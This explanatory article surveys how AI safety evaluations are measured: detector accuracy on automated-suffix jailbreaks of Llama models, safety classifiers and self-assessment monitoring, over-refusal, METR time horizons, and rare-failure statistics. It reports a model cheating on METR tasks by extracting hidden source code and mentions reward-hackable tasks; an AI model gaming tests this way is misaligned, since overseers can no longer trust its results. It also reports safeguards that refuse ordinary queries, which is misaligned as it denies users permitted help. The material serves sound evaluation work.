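*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate all three. The researchers sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using an attack that adds an automatically generated string of text to each request. One of them read all 1,040 responses and labelled 48 as successful attacks. The team then ran eight automated detectors on the same responses.

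Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 65 responses, including 45 of the 48. Its sensitivity was therefore 45/48, or 93.8%, and its precision was 45/65, or 69.2%. It let through 972 of the other 992 responses, which is a specificity of 98.0%. The same arithmetic gives the figures for the other detectors:

| Detector | Kind | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
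| List of refusal phrases | Fixed rule | 85.4% | 97.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Classifier | 93.8% | 98.0% | 69.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | Classifier | 56.3% | 99.4% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Classifier | 27.1% | 95.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | Model judge | 66.7% | 98.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | Model judge | 79.2% | 98.8% | 76.0% |
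| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, stated criteria | Model judge | 85.4% | 97.6% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | Model judge | 81.3% | 99.2% | 83.0% |

These figures compare the detectors with one person's labels. With only 48 successes, one extra miss lowers sensitivity by about two percentage points, so small differences in that column mean little.

### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

A fixed rule searches the text for particular words or patterns. The rule in this comparison counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of 37 phrases that are common in refusals. It takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but it ignores meaning. The list includes "never" and "cannot", so a harmful answer containing either word is counted as a refusal. Wan and colleagues also give the example of a model that is asked for fake news, writes an obvious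 joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. The rule counts this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse. Rules work better for failures with a fixed form, such as a leaked phone number.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. It usually needs less computing power than a large general-purpose model, and it can recognise harmful content that no list of phrases would catch. But it can recognise only the categories it has learned, and only from the text it receives. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. It also received each response without the request, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The team also tried a classifier for toxic language, which flagged three responses,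 none of them from the 48 successful attacks. Most of those attacks had produced harmful instructions in civil language.

A classifier that guards a widely used product can refuse harmless requests and make the model more expensive to run. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary post, reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. The full paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a cheaper version that added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

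*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates the next generation. In one version, a classifier reads the request and response together for every exchange. The final version first applies a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and passes an exchange to the larger classifier only if the probe's score is above a threshold.

| | Classifier on every exchange | Probe first, then classifier |
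|---|---|---|
| Computing overhead, relative to the previous generation | 150% | 3.5% |
| Rate at which red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities | 0.00885 | 0.00505 |
| Share of production queries refused | 0.038% | 0.050% |

The final version reduced computing overhead by a factor of about 40, and red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities 43% less often. But it refused about 500 of every million queries instead of 380. The vulnerability rate is the closest the evaluation comes to a detection rate, but it doesn't measure sensitivity because it also depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers were. The refusal rate is an upper limit on false refusals, since some of the refused queries were presumably harmful.

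Other safeguards may raise false alarms much more often. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026), the blogger thezvi estimated that about 5% of a user's ordinary queries triggered the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and thought Anthropic had deliberately prioritised avoiding misses. The estimate is informal, but it is a hundred times the 0.05% in the evaluation. These false alarms were also less disruptive than refusals, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over the query.

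### Model judges and human experts

A model judge receives the output, often the request as well, and a prompt that describes what to look for. Developers can change what counts as unsafe by rewriting the prompt, without collecting new training examples, and the verdict can include reasons. The main drawback is that every output requires an extra call to a capable model.

The wording of a model judge's prompt matters a great deal. All four model judges in Wan and colleagues' comparison were GPT-4o, yet their sensitivity ranged from 66.7% to 85.4%. Of the eight detectors compared, the yes-or-no judge with stated criteria agreed best with the human labels. The prompts differed in several ways, so the stated criteria may not fully explain its lead. When a judge scores outputs on a scale, the result also depends on the cutoff. Counting a score of 3 or more out of 5 as a success gave an attack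 success rate of 4.6%, while counting only a score of 5, as some published studies do, gave 1.3% from the same verdicts.

Assessing a conversation takes much less computation if the model that generated the responses also does the assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then generates an assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the only extra computation is processing the instruction and generating a few words.

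With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Those percentages measure agreement with another model, so harmful conversations that both missed don't lower them. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Self-assessment is used alongside other safeguards to point reviewers to conversations worth reading. This is an easier task than measuring how safe the model is, for which self-grading would be a poor choice.

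Human experts can check claims that an automated judge may accept at face value, such as that a piece of code would work. They are slow and expensive, and they can miss errors outside their expertise. The annotator for Wan and colleagues noticed that a person with programming experience can assess a code snippet but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

Experts also disagree with each other. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The team kept only the preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence, but still estimated that human researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels, where guessing would give 50%. The test has only 92 pairs of proposals, so chance could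 move the model's result by about ten percentage points either way. Judging research proposals is also less clear-cut than recognising most unsafe outputs, so experts may well disagree less about unsafe outputs.

### What counts as a successful attack

Judges sometimes disagree because they define harm differently, not because one of them has made an error. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judging model.

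An attack can be counted as successful if the model did what the request asked, or, more strictly, only if the output could hurt someone. The list of refusal phrases can't show that either standard was met, because it counts anything that isn't a refusal as a success. The HarmBench classifier checks for a clear instance of the requested behaviour, while Llama Guard 3 assesses whether the text is unsafe. The human labels used both standards, depending on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, it was enough that the model gave steps towards the goal, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the output had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count.

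These definitions lead to different verdicts on the same text. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes-or-no judge with stated criteria treated it as parody. The eight detectors agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and nearly all of those were failed attacks. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had labelled as successful attacks.

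The choice of detector could reverse a comparison between models. According to the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, a difference that chance could easily explain. Llama-3 looked safer under the HarmBench classifier, which gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, but Llama-2 looked safer under OpenAI Moderation, which gave 3.5% and 7.7%.

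Large differences were more consistent across detectors. The team also tried a second attack, which disables part of a model's internal mechanism for refusing. Its measured success rate was far higher than the first attack's with every detector, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

The experiment used one set of English requests, two old models and a single annotator, so it doesn't rank today's detectors. It does support the team's advice that researchers should state what they count as harm, check the judge against a small labelled sample, and publish the judge's prompt, model version and cutoff. Researchers comparing models or attacks should also consider repeating the comparison with a second judge.

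### A hundred unsafe outputs in a million

Unsafe outputs are usually much rarer in ordinary use than in red-teaming, so a flag in ordinary use is less likely to be correct. Suppose a model produces 1 million outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, and a detector catches 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones. The detector would flag 95 unsafe outputs and about 5,000 safe ones, so only about 2% of the flagged outputs would be unsafe.

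| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The detector raises about 5,000 false alarms for 95 true ones, so its precision is 1.9%, and a reviewer would read about 54 flagged outputs to find each unsafe one. If 10,000 of the million outputs were unsafe, the same detector's precision would be 66%.

Precision measured on red-team data can therefore be much higher than precision in everyday use. Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 69.2% in the comparison above, where 4.6% of responses were successful attacks. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only 1 output in 10,000 was unsafe, its precision would be under 0.5%. Both would probably change somewhat, because everyday outputs contain fewer borderline cases than responses to attacks.

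A second, more careful judge can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it reads only the flagged outputs, confirms 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the safe ones. About 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises to 47%. This assumes the second judge doesn't tend to repeat the first detector's mistakes. The second judge also can't catch the five unsafe outputs that the first detector missed.

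### Correcting a failure rate for a judge's errors

Developers who want to know how often a model fails don't need to identify every failure. If they know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true failure rate from the share of outputs that the judge flags. Let p be the true failure rate, q the flagged share, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge flags a share s of the failures and a share 1 − c of everything else:

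$$q = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p).$$

Solving for p gives

$$p=\frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

If a judge flags 5% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the corrected failure rate is 0.03/0.88, or 3.4%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 34 are failures. The judge catches about 31 of those and wrongly flags about 19 of the rest, for a total of 50.

The corrected failure rate depends heavily on specificity, because most outputs are safe. At a specificity of 97% the corrected rate would be 2.3%, and at 99% it would be 4.5%. If the developer had estimated 98% by having people check 200 safe outputs, four of which the judge had wrongly flagged, the 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from about 95% to 99.2%, and the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.7%.

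The correction is almost useless for very rare failures. In the example with a million outputs, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.01% if the specificity is exactly 99.5%. If the developer estimates the specificity as 99.49% instead, the corrected rate is below zero.

The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the outputs being judged as on those used to measure its errors. This assumption failed in Wan and colleagues' results, where the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3 but only 5 of the 22 on Llama-2. Correcting the measured attack success rates with the classifier's average sensitivity and specificity raises Llama-2's from 4.4% to 6.9% and Llama-3's from 1.9% to 2.4%. By the human labels, the rates were 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, so the classifier had ranked the models in the wrong order and the correction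 widened the gap between them. A developer therefore needs to measure the judge's errors separately for each model, and again after any training that rewards the model for passing that judge.

### When refusing is the failure

Anthropic's post *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means saying it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. It describes a safety evaluation as measuring whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. A refusal rate doesn't measure this directly.

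Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. Such a model could do well on a refusal test while offering a person in crisis no support or route to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends that models help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that could enable harm. A test that records only whether the model refused would mark many of those answers as failures.

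The test also has to include harmless requests. A model that decides whether to refuse acts as a detector of harmful requests. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful requests it refuses, and its specificity is the share of harmless requests it answers. A model can reach a sensitivity of 100% by refusing everything, so the refusal rate on harmful requests alone can't distinguish a careful model from an indiscriminate one. The harmless requests should also resemble the harmful ones. Business Standard's account of the post gives the example of a model that shouldn't provide instructions for a cyberattack but should be able to explain how organisations can defend against one.

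Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) applies this idea in a public ranking of models. Its Safety Index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm, then averages the two results, giving more weight to refusals. If refusals counted for two-thirds of a simple weighted average (an invented figure), a model that refused everything would still score 67 out of 100. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 92.

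The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It also tests proprietary models through their developers' services but open models without safety classifiers, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from filters rather than the models themselves.

Reporting the two results separately avoids having to choose weights. Anthropic has done this for conversations about suicide and self-harm, where its models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of requests that showed a clear risk and refused at most 0.075% of harmless ones. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic asks for results on both kinds of failure and for results by severity, since an average can hide poor responses to the most serious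 cases.

### Checking judges against experts

Evaluations on this scale usually rely on model judges, which make systematic errors. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that these judges may overlook harmful information, favour longer responses and prefer models from their own developer. A judge may also rate a harmful response as safe because it includes a warning. If a new model writes longer answers or adds more warnings, such a judge could rate it as safer than the old one even if it isn't.

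Anthropic's wellbeing guidance tells researchers who use a model as a judge to report how well it agrees with expert labels, to consider using a different model from those under test, and to read a sample of transcripts themselves. It also advises splitting a broad judgement into several pass-or-fail questions. For a conversation about self-harm, these might cover whether the response gave dangerous details and whether it pointed the person to help. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a similar approach in the company's own testing, where models grade Claude's responses and human review provides a further check.

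A simple agreement rate can be misleading. In Wan and colleagues' data, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human labels on 992 of 1,040 responses, or 95.4%. Reporting sensitivity and specificity would reveal the problem, and a developer also needs both to correct the measured failure rate.

Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* advises developers who build applications on Claude to use many automatically graded questions rather than a few that people grade carefully by hand. This advice is compatible with expert grading if experts label a sample large enough to measure the automated judge's errors and the judge grades everything else. Dividing the work this way saves less expert time where failures are rare, because experts may have to read many outputs before they find enough failures to estimate sensitivity.

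Anthropic also wants evaluations to report statistical uncertainty, so that readers can tell an improvement from noise. Its wellbeing guidance gives a rough minimum of 1,000 distinct items for simple single-question tests and 100 for complex multi-turn ones. If a model fails 5% of the items, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 items and 4.3 points with 100, not counting mistakes by the judge.

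## At what point does a model break down?

An average failure rate can hide that a model completes nearly all small tasks but very few large ones. A tester can show this by drawing a stress curve, which plots the failure rate as one source of difficulty varies and everything else is held as steady as possible. The model's breakdown point is where the curve crosses the highest failure rate the developer accepts. Researchers have drawn such curves for task length, the number of turns in a conversation, the amount of text a model has to read, and problem complexity.

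It is difficult to vary task length while holding everything else steady. A bug that takes a programmer a day to fix usually involves more files and vaguer instructions than one that takes ten minutes, so a curve for task length partly reflects those differences too.

### Task length and the time horizon

METR introduced the best-known method for measuring how long a task a model can complete in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Most of these times come from professionals whom METR pays to do the same tasks as the models, with the same instructions, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make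 a thousand-hour task.

The current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model tries each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}$$

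Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success changes each time the length doubles. (METR writes the formula with a different logarithm, which only changes the units of β.)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. At 4 hours the odds of success are 1 to 1, and each halving of the length multiplies them by e^0.6, or about 1.82. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which takes ln 4/0.6, or 2.31, halvings:

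$$t_{80}=240\text{ minutes}\times 2^{-2.31}\approx 48\text{ minutes}.$$

By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is only about 71 seconds. That is this model's breakdown point for a developer who tolerates failure in only 1% of attempts, compared with 4 hours for one who tolerates failure in half.

The slope determines whether the model declines gradually or collapses. These two invented models have the same 50% horizon:

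| Task length | Failure rate, slope 0.6 | Failure rate, slope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 23% | 0.2% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 5% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 65% | 95% |
| 16 hours | 77% | 99.8% |

The model with the steeper slope is far more dependable on short tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 2 hours 54 minutes. Real models look more like the one with the gradual slope. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

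METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

A model with a 50% success rate can still perform consistently on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must separate the tasks it always passed from those it always failed.

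Where a model breaks down likely depends partly on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

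Equal proportional increases in human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

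### Why the same results give different horizons

The strongest models now pass many of the suite's hardest tasks, so their estimated horizons depend heavily on how METR analyses the results. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

METR (2026) reports in a March post on its modelling choices that Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few of them flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

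A handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate as much as the shape of the curve does. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores were legitimate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts by its professionals fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, METR uses an estimate, and 80% of those fall within a factor of four. The longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimates, because some tasks are listed as that long only through error. One rough correction for this noise reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR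 is very unsure how large the correction should be.

Another correction has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models alike barely changes the trend, but it directly shifts the task length at which a model appears to break down.

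### Counting a cheat as a failure

The largest disagreement came from deciding what counts as a failure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model with the unusually high rate of detected cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

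METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly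 beyond the state of the art.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant for someone deciding what work to give the model, because a cheat doesn't give users the solution they asked for. Even that figure could be too high, because any cheating METR missed counts as success. It could also change with the wording of the instructions, which METR believes affects how often models cheat.

The difficulty has persisted since that model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

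### More turns and more text

A model can also break down on a short task if the user explains it bit by bit. In May 2025, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce published *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete requests, such as maths problems and coding tasks, into several pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole request at once.

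The researchers also put all the pieces into a single message as a list. Models did nearly as well with the list as with the original request, so the rewording wasn't the main problem. Models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept using those assumptions after the user supplied the missing facts.

When the team split a smaller set of requests into varying numbers of pieces, most of the drop in performance appeared as soon as there were two turns. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled, so a tester who ran each conversation once could easily misjudge them. The experiment covers only requests that start out incomplete, so it doesn't show that a model gets worse over a long conversation in which every request is complete.

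Long conversations also give a model more text to read, which can by itself worsen its performance. Du, Tian and colleagues tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025) by adding irrelevant text to maths, coding and question-answering problems given to five models. They checked that the models could still retrieve the information they needed, but performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, at lengths well within what the models' developers said they could handle.

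Distraction by the extra text can't fully explain the drop in performance. Performance also fell when the team replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and even when they masked it so that the model could use only the relevant words. A common test of long inputs asks a model to find one fact in a large document. A model could pass that test and still reason worse at that length than on a short input.

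Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may break down at other points.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that models' performance collapsed suddenly as problems became more complex. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

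On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The Apple team took these results as evidence of a basic limit in how such models reason.

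Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He later said that he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but it raised serious objections. The Apple test required a complete list of moves, and the longer lists could not fit into a response. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which would need more than 300,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move. The main models in the study could write at most 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the moves, models could write one.

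His other objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The Apple team included such cases and scored the models as failing them.

Output limits explain only part of the collapse. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which should fit within the limits, yet models were already failing at about that size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., July 2025) repeated the experiments and let the model solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. Writing a program is also a different test, since it shows that a model can specify the procedure but not that it can carry it out hundreds of times without error.

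On River Crossing, the same researchers found that models easily solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the tests included only solvable ones. Puzzles that large are easy, though, because they are solvable only with a boat that holds at least four people, and one pair can then ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The Apple team had also reported failures on a solvable puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves but requires some search. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

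A collapse can also come from the choice of scale. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, however large the puzzle. Its chance of completing the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake is 0.999 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model seems to suddenly lose the ability to reason when its accuracy is plotted against the number of disks, but plotting accuracy against the number of moves shows rare slips accumulating steadily. This calculation can't explain why the models wrote out less reasoning on harder puzzles, but a steep drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in ability.

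Sinha and colleagues later measured those slips directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025). They gave models the plan and the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. Models made more mistakes per step once their own earlier mistakes were in the text they were reading, though reasoning models largely avoided this. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one response.

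Two months later, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call to the model produced a single move, and the researchers chose each move by a vote among several calls. They also supplied the strategy, so the result is weak evidence of the model's ability to plan. But it shows that the breakdown point for carrying out the moves depends on the system around the model as well as on the model.

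Part of the original finding still holds, since reasoning models from early 2025 made mistakes on solvable puzzles whose answers were short enough to write out. The scores of zero on impossible puzzles and on puzzles whose answers were too long to fit were caused by faults in the test. The remaining failures don't establish a fixed limit on reasoning.

Such faults also turn up in more practical tests. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, were easy to reward-hack or had scoring errors. A tester can catch many of these faults by having a person or a reference program solve every task, checking that a full answer fits within the output limit, and reading the failed attempts around the point where the curve bends. An output limit or an impossible task makes every attempt fail at the same size, whereas a model's own mistakes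 tend to occur at different places in different attempts.

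## How are rare failures found and counted?

Some failures stay rare however hard the task is, and a test of ordinary size will probably contain none of them. If a test finds no failures, testers can conclude only that the failure rate is below some limit, which can still allow many failures once millions of people use the model. Testers can learn more by concentrating on situations where failures are likely and correcting the estimated rate for that focus, or by extrapolating from the most worrying test results. But both methods rely on an assumption about failures that nobody has seen yet.

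### What a clean result allows

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the tester would need 3 million clean tests.

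*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to public safety tests. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the rate of harmful responses. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 such prompts would still have a clean run 59% of the time.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a smaller number of templates, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. The standard correction divides the number of tests by

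$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If 3,000 prompts come from 300 templates and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The prompts are then worth about 1,580 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.19%. If every version of a template always gave the same result, the prompts would be worth only 300 tests and the limit would be 1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

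Published results don't always contain enough information to make the correction. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts got a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card gives only the number of prompts affected. As Kaur points out, a reader can't work out how often an individual response was harmful, which is what matters to users.

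The tests also have to be a representative sample of real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set of attacks with 9,089 real user messages, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. The messages came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. If the sample isn't representative, the 3/n limit applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test. The limit also covers only failures that the judge detects, so if the judge catches 80% of failures, the limit becomes 3/n divided by 0.8.

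### Testing more often where failures are likely

A tester who suspects that certain situations cause failures can test them more often than they occur in real use, and then give each result a weight that undoes the imbalance. This is called importance sampling. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u(x_i)}{t(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where u(x) is how often situation x occurs in real use, t(x) is how often it occurs in the tests, and c_i is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes.

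Suppose that restoring backups makes up 0.1% of a coding agent's real work. A tester runs 1,000 tests, half of them on backup tasks and half on a representative sample of everything else. Forty tests fail, all of them on backup tasks. Each backup test has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{40\times 0.002}{1{,}000}=0.00008=0.008\%.$$

The agent fails 8% of backup tasks, which make up 0.1% of its work, so a million real tasks would include about 80 of these failures. The 4% failure rate in testing is 500 times the real rate. But the tester has learned far more than 1,000 ordinary tests would have shown, since those would have included about one backup task and most likely no failures. Finding 40 failures would have taken about 500,000 ordinary tests.

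The estimate is much less reliable for the rest of the agent's work. Each test there has a weight of about 2, so a single failure would have raised the estimate from 0.008% to about 0.21%. The 500 tests outside the backup tasks found no failures, but that only limits the failure rate there to 0.6%, which is 75 times the overall estimate. Importance sampling can measure a known danger precisely with few tests, but it doesn't show that there are no others.

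The method also requires the tester to know how common the situation is in real use. If backups were really 0.3% of the agent's work, the failure rate would be three times as high. And the tests must have some chance of including every situation in which the agent can fail, because weighting can't correct for situations they never include.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Before using importance sampling, the tester has to work out which situations are likely to cause failures, and a model that rarely fails provides few examples to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) therefore studied earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often.

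The DeepMind team tested agents in two simulators. In one, the agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 330,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, more than the agent had made during training.

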